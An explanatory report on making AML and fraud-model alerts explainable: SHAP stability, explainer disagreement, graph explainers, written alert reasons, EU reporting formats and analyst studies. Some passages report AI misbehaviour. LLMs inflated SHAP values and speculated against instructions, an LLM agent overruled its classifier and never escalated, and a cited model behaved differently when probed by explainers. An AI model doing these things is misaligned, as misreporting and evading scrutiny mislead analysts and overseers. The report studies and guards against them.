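An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the bank repeats the calculation or slightly changes a case. A bank can test this in three ways:

- Explain the same alert 20 times with different random seeds and different samples from the same comparison group.
- Make a trivial change, such as turning a deposit of €9,500 into one of €9,510, and compare the explanations if the score has barely moved.
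- Retrain the model with another random seed and explain the same alerts again.

A reasonable pass mark for the repeated runs is that the analyst is shown the same reasons, with the same directions, in at least 19 of 20 runs. If the runs fail, the bank can use a larger sample or show fewer reasons. Exact TreeSHAP with a fixed comparison group should pass every time. The pass mark for retraining has to be looser, because retraining may change the actual reasons for an alert.

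Researchers often summarise stability with Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree. For *m* rankings of *n* features,

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)].

To find *S*, add up each feature's ranks over all the rankings, subtract the average of these totals from each one, square the differences and add them. Suppose three runs rank cash, account age and foreign transfers as follows:

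| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Account age | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Foreign transfers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so *S* is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and *W* is 96/216, or 0.44. *W* would be 1 if all three runs gave the same ranking and 0 if every feature had the same total.

Uddin and Aziz drew 30 random samples of 200 payments each, ranked the features by importance in each sample, and calculated W for four models.

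| Model | SHAP method | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | TreeExplainer | 0.9912 |
| LSTM | DeepExplainer | 0.4962 |
| Transformer (another neural network for sequences) | GradientExplainer | 0.5092 |
| Graph neural network | KernelExplainer | 1.0000 |

They regard a value above 0.7 as suitable for documentation under US guidance on model risk, but they chose that threshold themselves and it is not an EU rule. The graph network's perfect score is less useful than it looks, because SHAP ranked 64 internal numbers that the network had calculated instead of the 431 original features. Knowing that one of those internal numbers is consistently important doesn't help an analyst much.

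The test also provides little evidence about individual alerts. Each sample contained different payments, so W measures whether the overall ranking depends on which payments the researchers drew. It does not measure whether the same payment would get the same explanation twice.

W can also hide changes in the features that matter most to analysts. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, and W for their 79 features was 0.9775. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But a feature recording the use of revolving credit in one month had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A feature that ranks in the middle overall may still be the main reason for a particular alert.

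Under its formula, W barely changes when the top few features in a long list are reordered. If the five most important of 79 features swapped places at random in every run and the other 74 never moved, W would still be about 0.9998. A bank should therefore count how often the reasons shown to analysts change, and treat W over all features as background information.

Stability varies with the explainer and the model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, though no method can be expected to perform best on every dataset and model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability score on German credit data ranged from 0.636 for LightGBM to 0.791 for a random forest. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested a neural network on banking and home-loan data, and both SHAP and LIME averaged below the paper's 0.50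 threshold for stability. The studies define stability differently, so a bank can't compare their scores with its own.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that stability and faithfulness are also separate properties. Software that gave "large cash deposits" as the reason for every alert would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would usually be wrong.

### Comparing two explainers

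Another check is to explain the same alerts with two methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction, but hardly at all about the exact numbers. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy had counted for or against refusal.

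Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. If one explanation lists cash, foreign transfers and account age, and the other lists cash, account age and round amounts, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is one-third. Two other measures add the requirement that features have the same direction of effect, and the last two compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user.

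The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has more features. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

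Much of this disagreement does not show that any method is wrong. Four of the six methods used gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while SHAP compares a case with other cases. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if both methods were set up to answer the same question. They suggest checking, in order, that:

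1. both methods explain the same output and use the same features;
2. both use the same comparison group and treat missing features in the same way;
3. each result stays close to one calculated with a much larger sample.

If the methods still differ after that, the disagreement is real. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP with identical settings are meant to produce the same values, so a bank can set a strict pass mark for them, such as the same top three features in 95% of alerts. For SHAP and LIME, investigating large differences is more sensible than requiring agreement.

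Uddin and Aziz made the stricter kind of comparison, explaining 200 payments with both the SHAP methods designed for each type of model and KernelExplainer, which runs Kernel SHAP. For the LSTM, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.4889, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This supports their conclusion that the two explainers are not interchangeable, but it does not mean, as they interpret it, that the explainers agree on about half of the rankings. They report no correlation for the other models, and without a comparison against a larger sample, it is unclear which method was further from the true Shapley values.

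Two explainers can also agree and both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a discriminatory model produced harmless-looking explanations under both LIME and KernelSHAP. The model detected the artificial records that these methods create and scored those records without discriminating. A bank that buys a model from a vendor should therefore also test how the model scores pairs of real customers who differ mainly in a sensitive feature.

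### Planting a pattern and looking for it

A bank can also test the explainer against a known right answer, which the checks so far lack. It plants an artificial clue in a copy of its training data, for example by changing the amounts of some suspicious payments to end in 37 cents. It then trains a copy of the model with the ending as a feature, and changes the ending on test payments to confirm that the model relies on it. A faithful explainer should rank the ending near the top for those payments, and the bank might require this in 95% of cases. The bank should also plant a combination of two features, because single clues are easier to find.

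The opposite test destroys what the model has learned. If the bank trains a copy of the model on randomly shuffled labels, the explanations should change substantially. If they do not, they probably describe the data more than the model. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, explanations pass if their cosine similarity to those of a randomised model is below 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the contributions have the same proportions. Their survey lists no published results of such tests for SHAP or LIME, so a bank should run its own.

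Both tests use copies of the model. They can show that the explanation software works on this kind of model and data, but not that a particular customer's explanation is right.

### Laundering in the links between accounts

A list of features can pass all these checks and still leave out the suspicious part of a case. Suppose an account receives €50,000 and sends €4,900 to each of ten people, a pattern known as a fan-out. A feature list might show ten transfers totalling €49,000, just as it would for a small firm paying its staff. Unlike the firm's staff, these ten people all send the money on to the same foreign account. In a chain, where each account passes the money to the next, each account may look normal on its own.

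Features that describe the network can capture some of these patterns, and SHAP can report their contributions, but an investigator still needs to know which accounts and payments were involved.

Graph explainers are methods for identifying the links that influenced a model's score. GNNExplainer, the best-known one, starts with the accounts and payments near the flagged payment and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights until a small set of links preserves as much information as possible about the model's prediction, then ranks the links by weight. Abolfadl describes two alternatives: PGExplainer, which trains a second model to produce the weights faster, and SubgraphX, which searches through possible groups of linked accounts. Some graph networks also calculate attention weights, which control how much each neighbour influences the result. Using these weights as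 an explanation requires no extra computation, but a link with a high weight did not necessarily change the score.

When a bank tests such a method, the number of candidate links affects how informative the results are. Abolfadl trained a fast explainer to imitate a slow one and reduced the median time from 575.6 to 2.38 milliseconds. The overlap between their top five links was 0.904, which suggests close agreement, but the correlation between their rankings was only −0.038. Both figures meant little because the median case had only one candidate link. Abolfadl therefore recommends publishing the number of candidate links with any such result.

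Abolfadl also prefers explanations such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold", because an investigator can check them against the account. The bank can easily test whether such an explanation is faithful to the model by running the model again without those payments.

### How much of a laundering ring an explainer finds

Shahbazi and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on the synthetic HI-Small data, which identify the payments in each laundering ring. For five flagged payments of each typology, they compared the payments that the explainer ranked highest with the other payments in the same ring. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of payments in both sets divided by the number in either. They counted only ring payments in the part of the network available to the model. The table shows the results for their best model.

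| Typology | Share of ring in view | GNNExplainer | Attention weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in: many accounts pay one | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Fan-out: one account pays many | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Cycle: money returns to its start | 88% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Scatter-gather: money splits up, then reunites | 100% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Gather-scatter: money collects, then splits up | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
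| Random: money takes an irregular path | 53.7% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Stack: layers of accounts, each paying the next | 24.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GNNExplainer's average overlap was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random choice. On average, GNNExplainer found only about 31% of the ring payments in view. The 21.4% average leaves out an eighth typology, the bipartite pattern, because none of its other ring payments were in view. Counting that pattern as zero would lower the average overlap to 18.7%.

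The stack pattern had the lowest overlap, at 4.09%, and only 24.41% of its ring was in the part of the network that the model saw. Together, these figures suggest that the explanations recovered roughly 1% of the whole ring. Shahbazi and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the model's limited view rather than to the explainer. This is partly convincing, because no explainer can select payments that the model never saw. But the 4.09% already excludes those payments, unless some of the five cases had none of the ring in view and were counted as zero. The other results also fit this account poorly. The random pattern had the highest overlap with only about half its ring in view, while the explainer scored 8.1% on gather-scatter, less than attention weights did, although that ring was fully in view.

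The share in view is also the same for the study's two-layer and three-layer models, although a third layer should let a model use information from one step further away. The explanations may therefore have covered a smaller area than the best model used.

A more basic problem with treating overlap as faithfulness is that overlap measures whether the explanation matches the laundering ring, not what determined the model's score. If the model flagged a payment because of its currency, for instance, a faithful explanation would include none of the ring. Shahbazi and colleagues could have distinguished the two by deleting the payments the explanation selected and measuring the change in score. The differences between individual patterns are also uncertain, because there are only five cases per typology.

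A bank that uses a graph explainer should therefore report how much the score falls when the selected links are removed and how much of each known ring the explainer finds. It should also tell investigators how many steps from the flagged payment the model can see, because accounts beyond that distance are not cleared just because the explanation shows no link to them.

### Does the crypto study show that SHAP is unsuitable?

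Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* that SHAP is unsuitable for explaining money-laundering detection. They applied it to a model of cryptocurrency transactions and found that the main features included the transaction's value, the year and the day of the week. They object that SHAP splits a score into separate contributions from each feature, whereas laundering depends on how transactions are connected. They add that a high value could equally indicate a wealthy customer's legitimate transfer, a theft or an attempt to hide the origin of money.

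The objection about high values is sound, and it applies to any explanation that leaves out the context. But the experiment does not show that SHAP cannot explain connections. The LightGBM model used only the features of individual transactions, so there were no connections for SHAP to explain. SHAP's finding that the model relied on value and dates appears correct, and the fault lay in the model's limited inputs.

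A fair test would apply SHAP to a model that uses the links. Interaction values can show that two features mattered together, and Sarpong and Commey mention versions of SHAP for graphs. A bank could also treat each linked payment as a feature and calculate its contribution. Ten payments have only 1,024 combinations, so an exact calculation would be feasible. The resulting list of contributions would name the payments on the money's path, though someone would still have to draw that path.

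The alternative that Na and colleagues propose also has a faithfulness problem. Its "path" is a chain of concepts, not payments, which a language model assigned to the transaction and which runs from a type of anomaly down to keywords. The method selects the path that most resembles the transaction and related news events, without using the detection model's score. Replacing the detection model's weights with random numbers would therefore leave the explanation unchanged, so it would fail the randomisation test. The concepts are also inputs to the detection model, so they may well have influenced the score, but the explanation doesn't measure whether they did.

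Na and colleagues also asked 24 professionals to rate both kinds of explanation, and the professionals preferred the new one. The new explanation was a written account with added expert knowledge and context, while the other was a summary of features, so the professionals may have preferred the writing or the extra information rather than the method. Their ratings also can't show which explanation was true to the model.

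## Turning model output into a written reason

An analyst can't use a list of SHAP values as a reason, even if the list is faithful, because it contains feature names and numbers in log-odds without the dates, amounts or context that would show why the behaviour looks odd. The bank can set rules in advance for most of the work of turning the list into sentences, whether or not a language model writes the final text.

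### From features to sentences

Suppose the man who paid cash into a new account and sent money abroad opened the account on 2 March. Between 9 and 20 March he made five cash deposits totalling €14,200, and on 23 March he sent €13,500 to a payee abroad he had never paid before.

A real model might have a dozen features for the cash alone, covering different periods and counts. The bank can assign each feature to a reason code, a standard label with fixed wording such as "unusual cash deposits", and add up the contributions under each code. If some features under one code raise the score and others lower it, the bank should keep both totals, because a small net figure can hide two large ones. A code for "cash in, then money abroad" also helps, because the cash deposits and transfers abroad raised the man's score mainly in combination.

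Writing the codes can also reveal problems with the model. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a study of money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money), found that the most important feature across customers was age in days. Older customers tended to score higher, but being 71, for example, is not a reason for suspicion. If a bank can't write an acceptable reason for an important feature, it should reconsider using that feature instead of rewording the reason.

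The next step is to compare each value with the customer's own past and with a peer group. The man's account is three weeks old, so the best substitute for his past is what he told the bank when he opened the account. His peer group might be other personal accounts less than three months old. The SHAP calculation should use the same group, or the written reason and the SHAP contribution will use different comparisons.

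Short account histories can also distort features. The money-mule model compares activity over seven days with activity over 180 days, and a high value might be written up as "a sudden spike in inflows". If such a feature divides the seven-day total by the 180-day total, any account that opened within the past week and has received money will have the maximum value of 1, however ordinary its payments.

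The bank can then map groups of reason codes to typologies. A simple mapping might look like this:

| Reason codes | Condition to check in the payment records | Typology |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cash; new foreign payee | At least 80% of the cash left within two weeks | Passing on other people's money |
| Unusual cash | Several deposits just below a reporting threshold | Splitting deposits |
| Sudden activity | No payments in the previous six months | Reactivated dormant account |
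| Any other combination | None | None assigned |

The condition is necessary because SHAP values do not show the order of the payments or whether the same money came in and went out. The last row keeps the system from matching every alert to a known typology. A typology describes the payments, so a general model may have flagged the customer without having learned that typology.

The text should also include evidence against suspicion. Some of this comes from features that lowered the score, and the bank could reserve a place for whichever lowered it most. The rest comes from the customer file. All three features raised the man's score, so any evidence in his favour, such as a payee with the same surname, has to come from the file.

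Finally, the text should state what information the model lacked. Much of this is the same for every alert, such as the purpose of a payment or the customer's accounts at other banks, but some gaps are specific to one case. For example, the money-mule pipeline replaces missing numbers with zero, on the assumption that no record means no activity. This is usually sensible, but after a failed data transfer the explanation could state that a customer received no salary when the bank had failed to load the record.

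### A bad reason and a good one

A bad reason for the man's alert would be:

> High risk (73%). This customer is probably laundering money. Reasons: cash deposits 38%, foreign transfer 38%, new account 23%.

The 73% is a model's score, which at best estimates how often analysts found similar customers suspicious. The other percentages present the cash and the transfer as separate reasons. The analyst reads a conclusion before reviewing the case and has no amount or date to check.

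A better version, with the same model output, would be:

> This account needs review because the customer deposited cash and then sent money abroad. He opened the account on 2 March and paid in €14,200 in five cash deposits from 9 to 20 March. On 23 March he sent €13,500 to a payee abroad whom he had not paid before. When he opened the account, he told us to expect a salary of about €2,400 a month and no cash. In their first month, 98% of comparable new accounts received less cash. The cash and the transfer raised the score more together than separately. This pattern can occur when someone passes on money for others. The payee has the customer's surname, which counts against suspicion. The model had no data on the source of the cash, the purpose of the transfer or accounts at other banks. The first two need to be checked.

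An analyst who reads this knows what to ask for. If the man produces a contract for the sale of his car and an invitation to his sister's wedding, the analyst can close the alert without disputing the model's score.

### Letting a language model write the text

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft such texts. OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has used one for money-mule alerts, and its staff described the whole pipeline in the July 2026 study.

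Detection starts with a LightGBM model that uses 280 features. The training data contained 2,176 labelled records, of which 1,680 concerned mules identified by police seizure orders or the bank's investigators. OCBC added unlabelled customers as negative examples until there were five for every mule. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and raises an alert at a score of 0.8 or more. Analysts can investigate about 100 cases a week.

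On test data from December 2025, the model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. The test used only cases that analysts had reviewed, so the recall figure leaves out any mules in unreviewed cases. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Those figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129. The live results come from one month of deployment with three analysts, who saw the generated text alongside each alert and may have been swayed by it. The gain can't be attributed to the text, because OCBC also changed the detection model.

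For each alert, TreeSHAP calculates each feature's contribution to the score, and the system selects the ten features with the largest contributions in either direction. The language model receives each feature's name, meaning, value and contribution, with the median and 90th percentile across all cases. It also receives the customer's overall score and percentile. OCBC instructed it to identify red flags in plain language, cite only the ten features, avoid speculation, and give a reason and feature names for each flag in a fixed format. The language models ran on the bank's own hardware, so customer data did not leave the bank.

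OCBC compared three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 20 alerts that analysts had confirmed as mules. Independent evaluators scored the texts blind, from 1 to 5, on four criteria:

- factual accuracy: whether figures and features matched the evidence;
- typology plausibility: whether each flag linked a real pattern in the data to a recognised mule typology;
- completeness: whether the text covered the important signals, especially values above the 90th percentile;
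- actionability: whether an analyst could use the flags without rewording them.

| Average score or time | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Typology plausibility | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Actionability | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the fewest red flags per case (2.80, compared with 3.35 for Qwen and 3.55 for Gemma). Writing fewer flags may partly explain its low completeness score, but Gemma wrote the most and still scored lowest on completeness. Omissions deserve more weight than they have in the ranking, because an analyst can look up a doubtful figure but may never notice that a signal is missing.

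The most common errors were SHAP values exaggerated, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money. Qwen was more prone than GPT-OSS to inventing SHAP values and misstating percentiles. One published example contains a subtler mistake. It describes a customer with five open accounts as an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years, which is probably the customer's age. It also suggests an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes, which is speculation that OCBC had told the model to avoid. The analyst still confirmed the alert.

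Because all 20 customers in the comparison were mules, a language model that made everyone sound guilty could have scored well. The test can't show how the models would describe an innocent customer, or whether their texts would lead analysts to confirm more false alerts. The sample is also too small to distinguish models with similar scores. The difference of 0.15 between GPT-OSS and Qwen on typology plausibility is a total of three points across 20 texts.

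OCBC's analysts reported that the texts were easier to use than the SHAP charts they had before. They also valued the warnings about accounts where little money had moved so far, because they could monitor those accounts for a few weeks. But they compared the texts with charts, and fixed sentences from reason codes might have helped just as much. A better test would include such sentences, along with alerts that analysts had cleared.

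### Letting a language model investigate

Some systems also let a language model gather evidence and reach a verdict. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested one on PaySim, the simulated mobile-money data. An XGBoost model first scored the payments. The agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, then investigated 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the payment's details, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and the distance to similar past cases. It had to consult at least two of these sources, then choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give a written rationale.

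The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%). Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave 43 correct answers (71.7%). The two methods differed on eight payments, all of which the agent changed from "fraud" to "not fraud". Two of these payments were honest, but six were frauds that the classifier had caught. With so few differences, the agent's worse result could be due to chance. If its changes were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Still, the result does not support letting the agent overrule the classifier.

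In one case, an account that had received money from nine senders received another payment, of 411,566.70. The payment was fraudulent, and the classifier gave it a fraud probability of 0.677. The agent called this score the strongest evidence but still decided "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072). The agent gave the same kind of argument in all eight disagreements and never escalated a case.

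Sharma therefore proposed that a person review a case if the agent asks for this, or if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The agent's verdict would stand in all other cases. This rule would have sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent was wrong in both. Of the other 58 verdicts, 39 were correct.

Sharma developed the rule after seeing these cases, so its success in picking out two errors is weak evidence that it would work on new cases. The rule is also too lenient, because even if the reviewers had decided both cases correctly, the total would have been 41 correct decisions, fewer than the classifier made without an agent. If reviewers had received all eight disagreements and decided them correctly, the total would have been 45. A bank could start with that simpler rule and have the agent collect evidence rather than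 decide cases.

### Why fluent text can be unfaithful

The language model in a pipeline like OCBC's has no access to the detection model's calculation. It receives a summary and generates text that plausibly follows from it. A typical story about a money mule is plausible even if the case doesn't support every part, so the language model may add motives or connections that were not in the evidence. Phrases such as "this, combined with" can also make separate facts read like an argument that nobody has checked.

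Good risk scores are not evidence that the written justifications are good. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for negative reports about a person, then gives a risk score and a justification. With each of three language models, the average score was below 0.03 for prolific computer scientists and at least 0.73 for people under US sanctions. The paper lists the quality of the justifications as one of its measures but reports results only for the scores.

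Software can catch some unfaithful text before an analyst sees it. For each draft, it can:

- match every number and date with the case record, allowing only for rounding;
- require a feature name for each reason, and reject names that were not in the evidence;
- compare words such as "raised" or "unusually high" with the sign of the contribution and the stored percentile;
- confirm that the draft covers every reason code above a set contribution, including those that lowered the score;
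- reject any typology that the bank's mapping did not assign.

The first check would catch a SHAP value ten times too large. Having the language model leave gaps for figures and other software fill them in is safer still. However, none of these checks would reliably catch the mistake about the 32 years, because the number and the feature may both be real and only the meaning wrong. To prevent this, the bank can supply an approved phrase for each feature, such as "the customer is 32 years old", and let the language model only arrange and connect them. If a draft fails a check, the system can show the fixed sentences instead.

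The bank should also test the checks, for example by reversing the sign of a contribution in some drafts and counting how many of them pass. If an agent reaches its own verdict, the bank can change the evidence that the rationale describes as decisive and rerun the case. If the verdict stays the same every time, the rationale probably does not describe what determined it.

### What a suspicion report needs

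An analyst who still has doubts after investigating may propose a suspicion report to the FIU. A model score is of little use in that report because the FIU can't rerun the bank's model, and a score of 0.9 at one bank may mean something different at another. The European Union's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), part of the AMLR, lists what a suspicion must be based on: the customer and their counterparties, the size, nature and pattern of the activity, links between transactions, the origin, destination or use of the funds, or any other circumstance known to the firm, including whether the activity fits what the firm learned during due diligence.

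The FIU also has to pass on an analysis that others can use. AMLA's *Final Report ITS under Article 81(1) AMLR* (2026) proposes a common format for reports from FIUs to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. FIUs in participating countries must send the office the results of their analyses when they have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence within its remit. A prosecutor will want to know who paid whom, when, and why the payments look like a crime.

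For the man with the new account, the report could start from the dates and amounts in the alert, but it should add what the analyst found. Suppose the man said the cash came from selling a car, but he could not name the buyer and turned out never to have owned a car. That would be a much stronger ground for suspicion than any of the SHAP values. The report can mention that a model raised the alert, to explain how the bank noticed the payments.

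Some FIUs already require codes as well as a description. The *goAML Rejection Rules* (2024), guidance from Malta's FIU (the FIAU), require a firm to select at least one suspected underlying offence and allow "unknown" only if nothing points to a particular one. The FIAU uses automated rules to filter reports before accepting them. A bank could link its typologies to such codes, but it should not let software guess the offence. Money that passes quickly through an account may come from fraud, drugs or tax evasion, and the pattern alone rarely shows which.

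A language model can draft the report, but the firm remains responsible for the decision to send it. Transparency International EU's *Summary of the EU AML Institutional Framework* (2026) notes that the new rules prohibit firms from outsourcing the final decision to report.

### AMLA's draft format and the fear of bulk transfer

Article 69(3) of the AMLR requires AMLA to draft a common format for suspicion reports and transaction records. When AMLA (2026) opened a consultation on 2 July 2026, it explained that reporting differs from country to country, which makes it harder for firms to know what to report and for FIUs to exchange information. Reports would use a common set of data points, and firms would fill in only those relevant to their business and the suspicion.

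AMLA's *Consultation on the draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026) describes draft report templates for different types of firm, and draft templates for transaction records from banks and other financial institutions. All FIUs would have to implement these templates, as would firms that want to automate their reporting instead of using an FIU's own platform. Boffa reports in *AMLA promises to limit national add-ons to suspicion reports* that AMLA has also promised to limit how far national authorities can customise the reports.

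The AMLR gave AMLA until 10 July 2026 to submit the draft to the Commission, but a notice from Luxembourg's FIU (CRF), *AMLA launches consultation on a new suspicious transaction reporting format across the EU*, gives 20 September as the deadline for comments. The format will bind firms only once the Commission adopts it. AMLA's separate guidelines on indicators of suspicious activity are due by 10 July 2027, and banks will probably have to revise their typology mappings when they appear.

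Human Rights in Finance.EU, a campaign group that is also challenging in court the Dutch duty to report unusual transactions, objects that a standard format could turn targeted reports into routine bulk transfers of data. Its *HRIF.EU reactie aan AMLA* (2026) lists the proposed fields, which include nationality, occupation, electronic identifiers, negative news and the firm's internal risk rating. The group argues that the first report should contain only what the FIU needs to understand the suspicion, since the FIU can request the rest later. It adds that unusual behaviour is not necessarily suspicious, and that a firm's risk score is an assessment rather than evidence of crime.

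AMLA's promise that firms need only fill in relevant fields partly answers this objection. But a compliance officer may fear criticism for leaving something out more than for sending too much, and software can easily fill every field. The extra data may also go beyond the national FIU. AMLA is consulting on criteria that FIUs could apply automatically to structured data when sharing reports between countries, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*.

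On the other hand, a report with too little data causes delays. Firms normally have five working days to answer an FIU's request. The FIU can shorten this to less than 24 hours in urgent cases, but money may leave the next account within minutes. A sensible rule is to include a field only if the written suspicion depends on it. The report on the man would then include his five deposits, the transfer, the payee's details, the income he had told the bank to expect and his false account of the car sale. His nationality, his internal risk rating and the rest of his payments could wait until the FIU asked for them.

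## Testing explanations on the people who review alerts

An explanation can be faithful to the model and clearly written without helping anyone judge an alert, so a bank has to test whether it helps the people who will use it. The main experiments so far have not shown that SHAP and similar methods make reviewers more accurate, although in several of them explanations made reviewers more confident. None used real laundering alerts, and most could have missed a modest benefit.

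### What different tests can show

Some tests involve no people, such as checks of faithfulness and stability, or the comparison that Shahbazi and colleagues made between explanations and known laundering rings. These tests are easy to repeat and can show that an explanation is wrong about the model, but not whether it would change an analyst's decision.

Other tests give lay people a simplified task. This allows larger samples, but the results may not carry over to an analyst's job. A common task is to predict the model's output from an explanation, which analysts never have to do. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which success at this task did not predict better decisions.

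The most informative tests use professional analysts, real alerts and the analysts' usual tools. Few papers test explanations on any people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 that did, about 0.7% of the decade's research on explainable AI. Many of these papers recruited students, and several relied on only two or three experts.

### Students judging predictions with SHAP

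Weerts and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, ran two experiments with 159 participants in total. Their paper is about processing alerts, but the participants were mainly students, and none of the data came from a bank.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year, and judged whether each classification was right. This resembles an analyst's task of separating true alerts from false ones. The students judged each of ten cases twice, first with five features and the model's score, then with a SHAP explanation as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, indicated that the true difference was less than 5 percentage points. Judging each case twice may have contributed to this result,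 because people may stick to an answer they have just given.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant each case only once. Its 57 participants judged predictions, based on 13 features, about whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the estimate was much less precise. For explanations that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95% confidence interval ran from about half to 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer.

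SHAP did change what participants paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had no explanation. In the first experiment, participants cited the model's score more than anything except the features themselves. A test that introduces a score and an explanation together therefore can't separate their effects.

### Fraud analysts with a score and an explanation

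In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review real payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's fraud model to classify. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations listed the six features with the largest contributions according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models.

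| What the analysts saw | Decisions | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. The explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none was significantly better than the score alone. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, far more than a bank could reasonably expect from an explanation.

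The mix of cases was also artificial. Half the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. The stages always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results of the later ones.

The analysts' ratings only partly matched their performance. They found LIME the least helpful for working quickly, and it was the slowest of the three methods. But they rated TreeInterpreter most positively, even though it had the lowest accuracy.

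### The more realistic repeat

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments new to each analyst. They kept the actual fraud rate for these hard cases, about 15%, and used 500 payments per condition. Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. Two placebo conditions showed explanations that could not help, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

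The researchers also replaced accuracy with a cost-weighted measure, percent dollar regret. They assumed that blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may abandon the purchase or never return. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, and approving an honest payment earns four times its value, including future business. This gives

regret = (0.8 × honest value blocked + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × total honest value).

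Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she misses eight frauds and blocks ten honest payments, her accuracy is 82% and her regret is 9.4%. A colleague who misses four frauds and blocks 20 honest payments has lower accuracy (76%) but also lower regret (8.2%), so accuracy alone would rank the two analysts in the wrong order for this retailer.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
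|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

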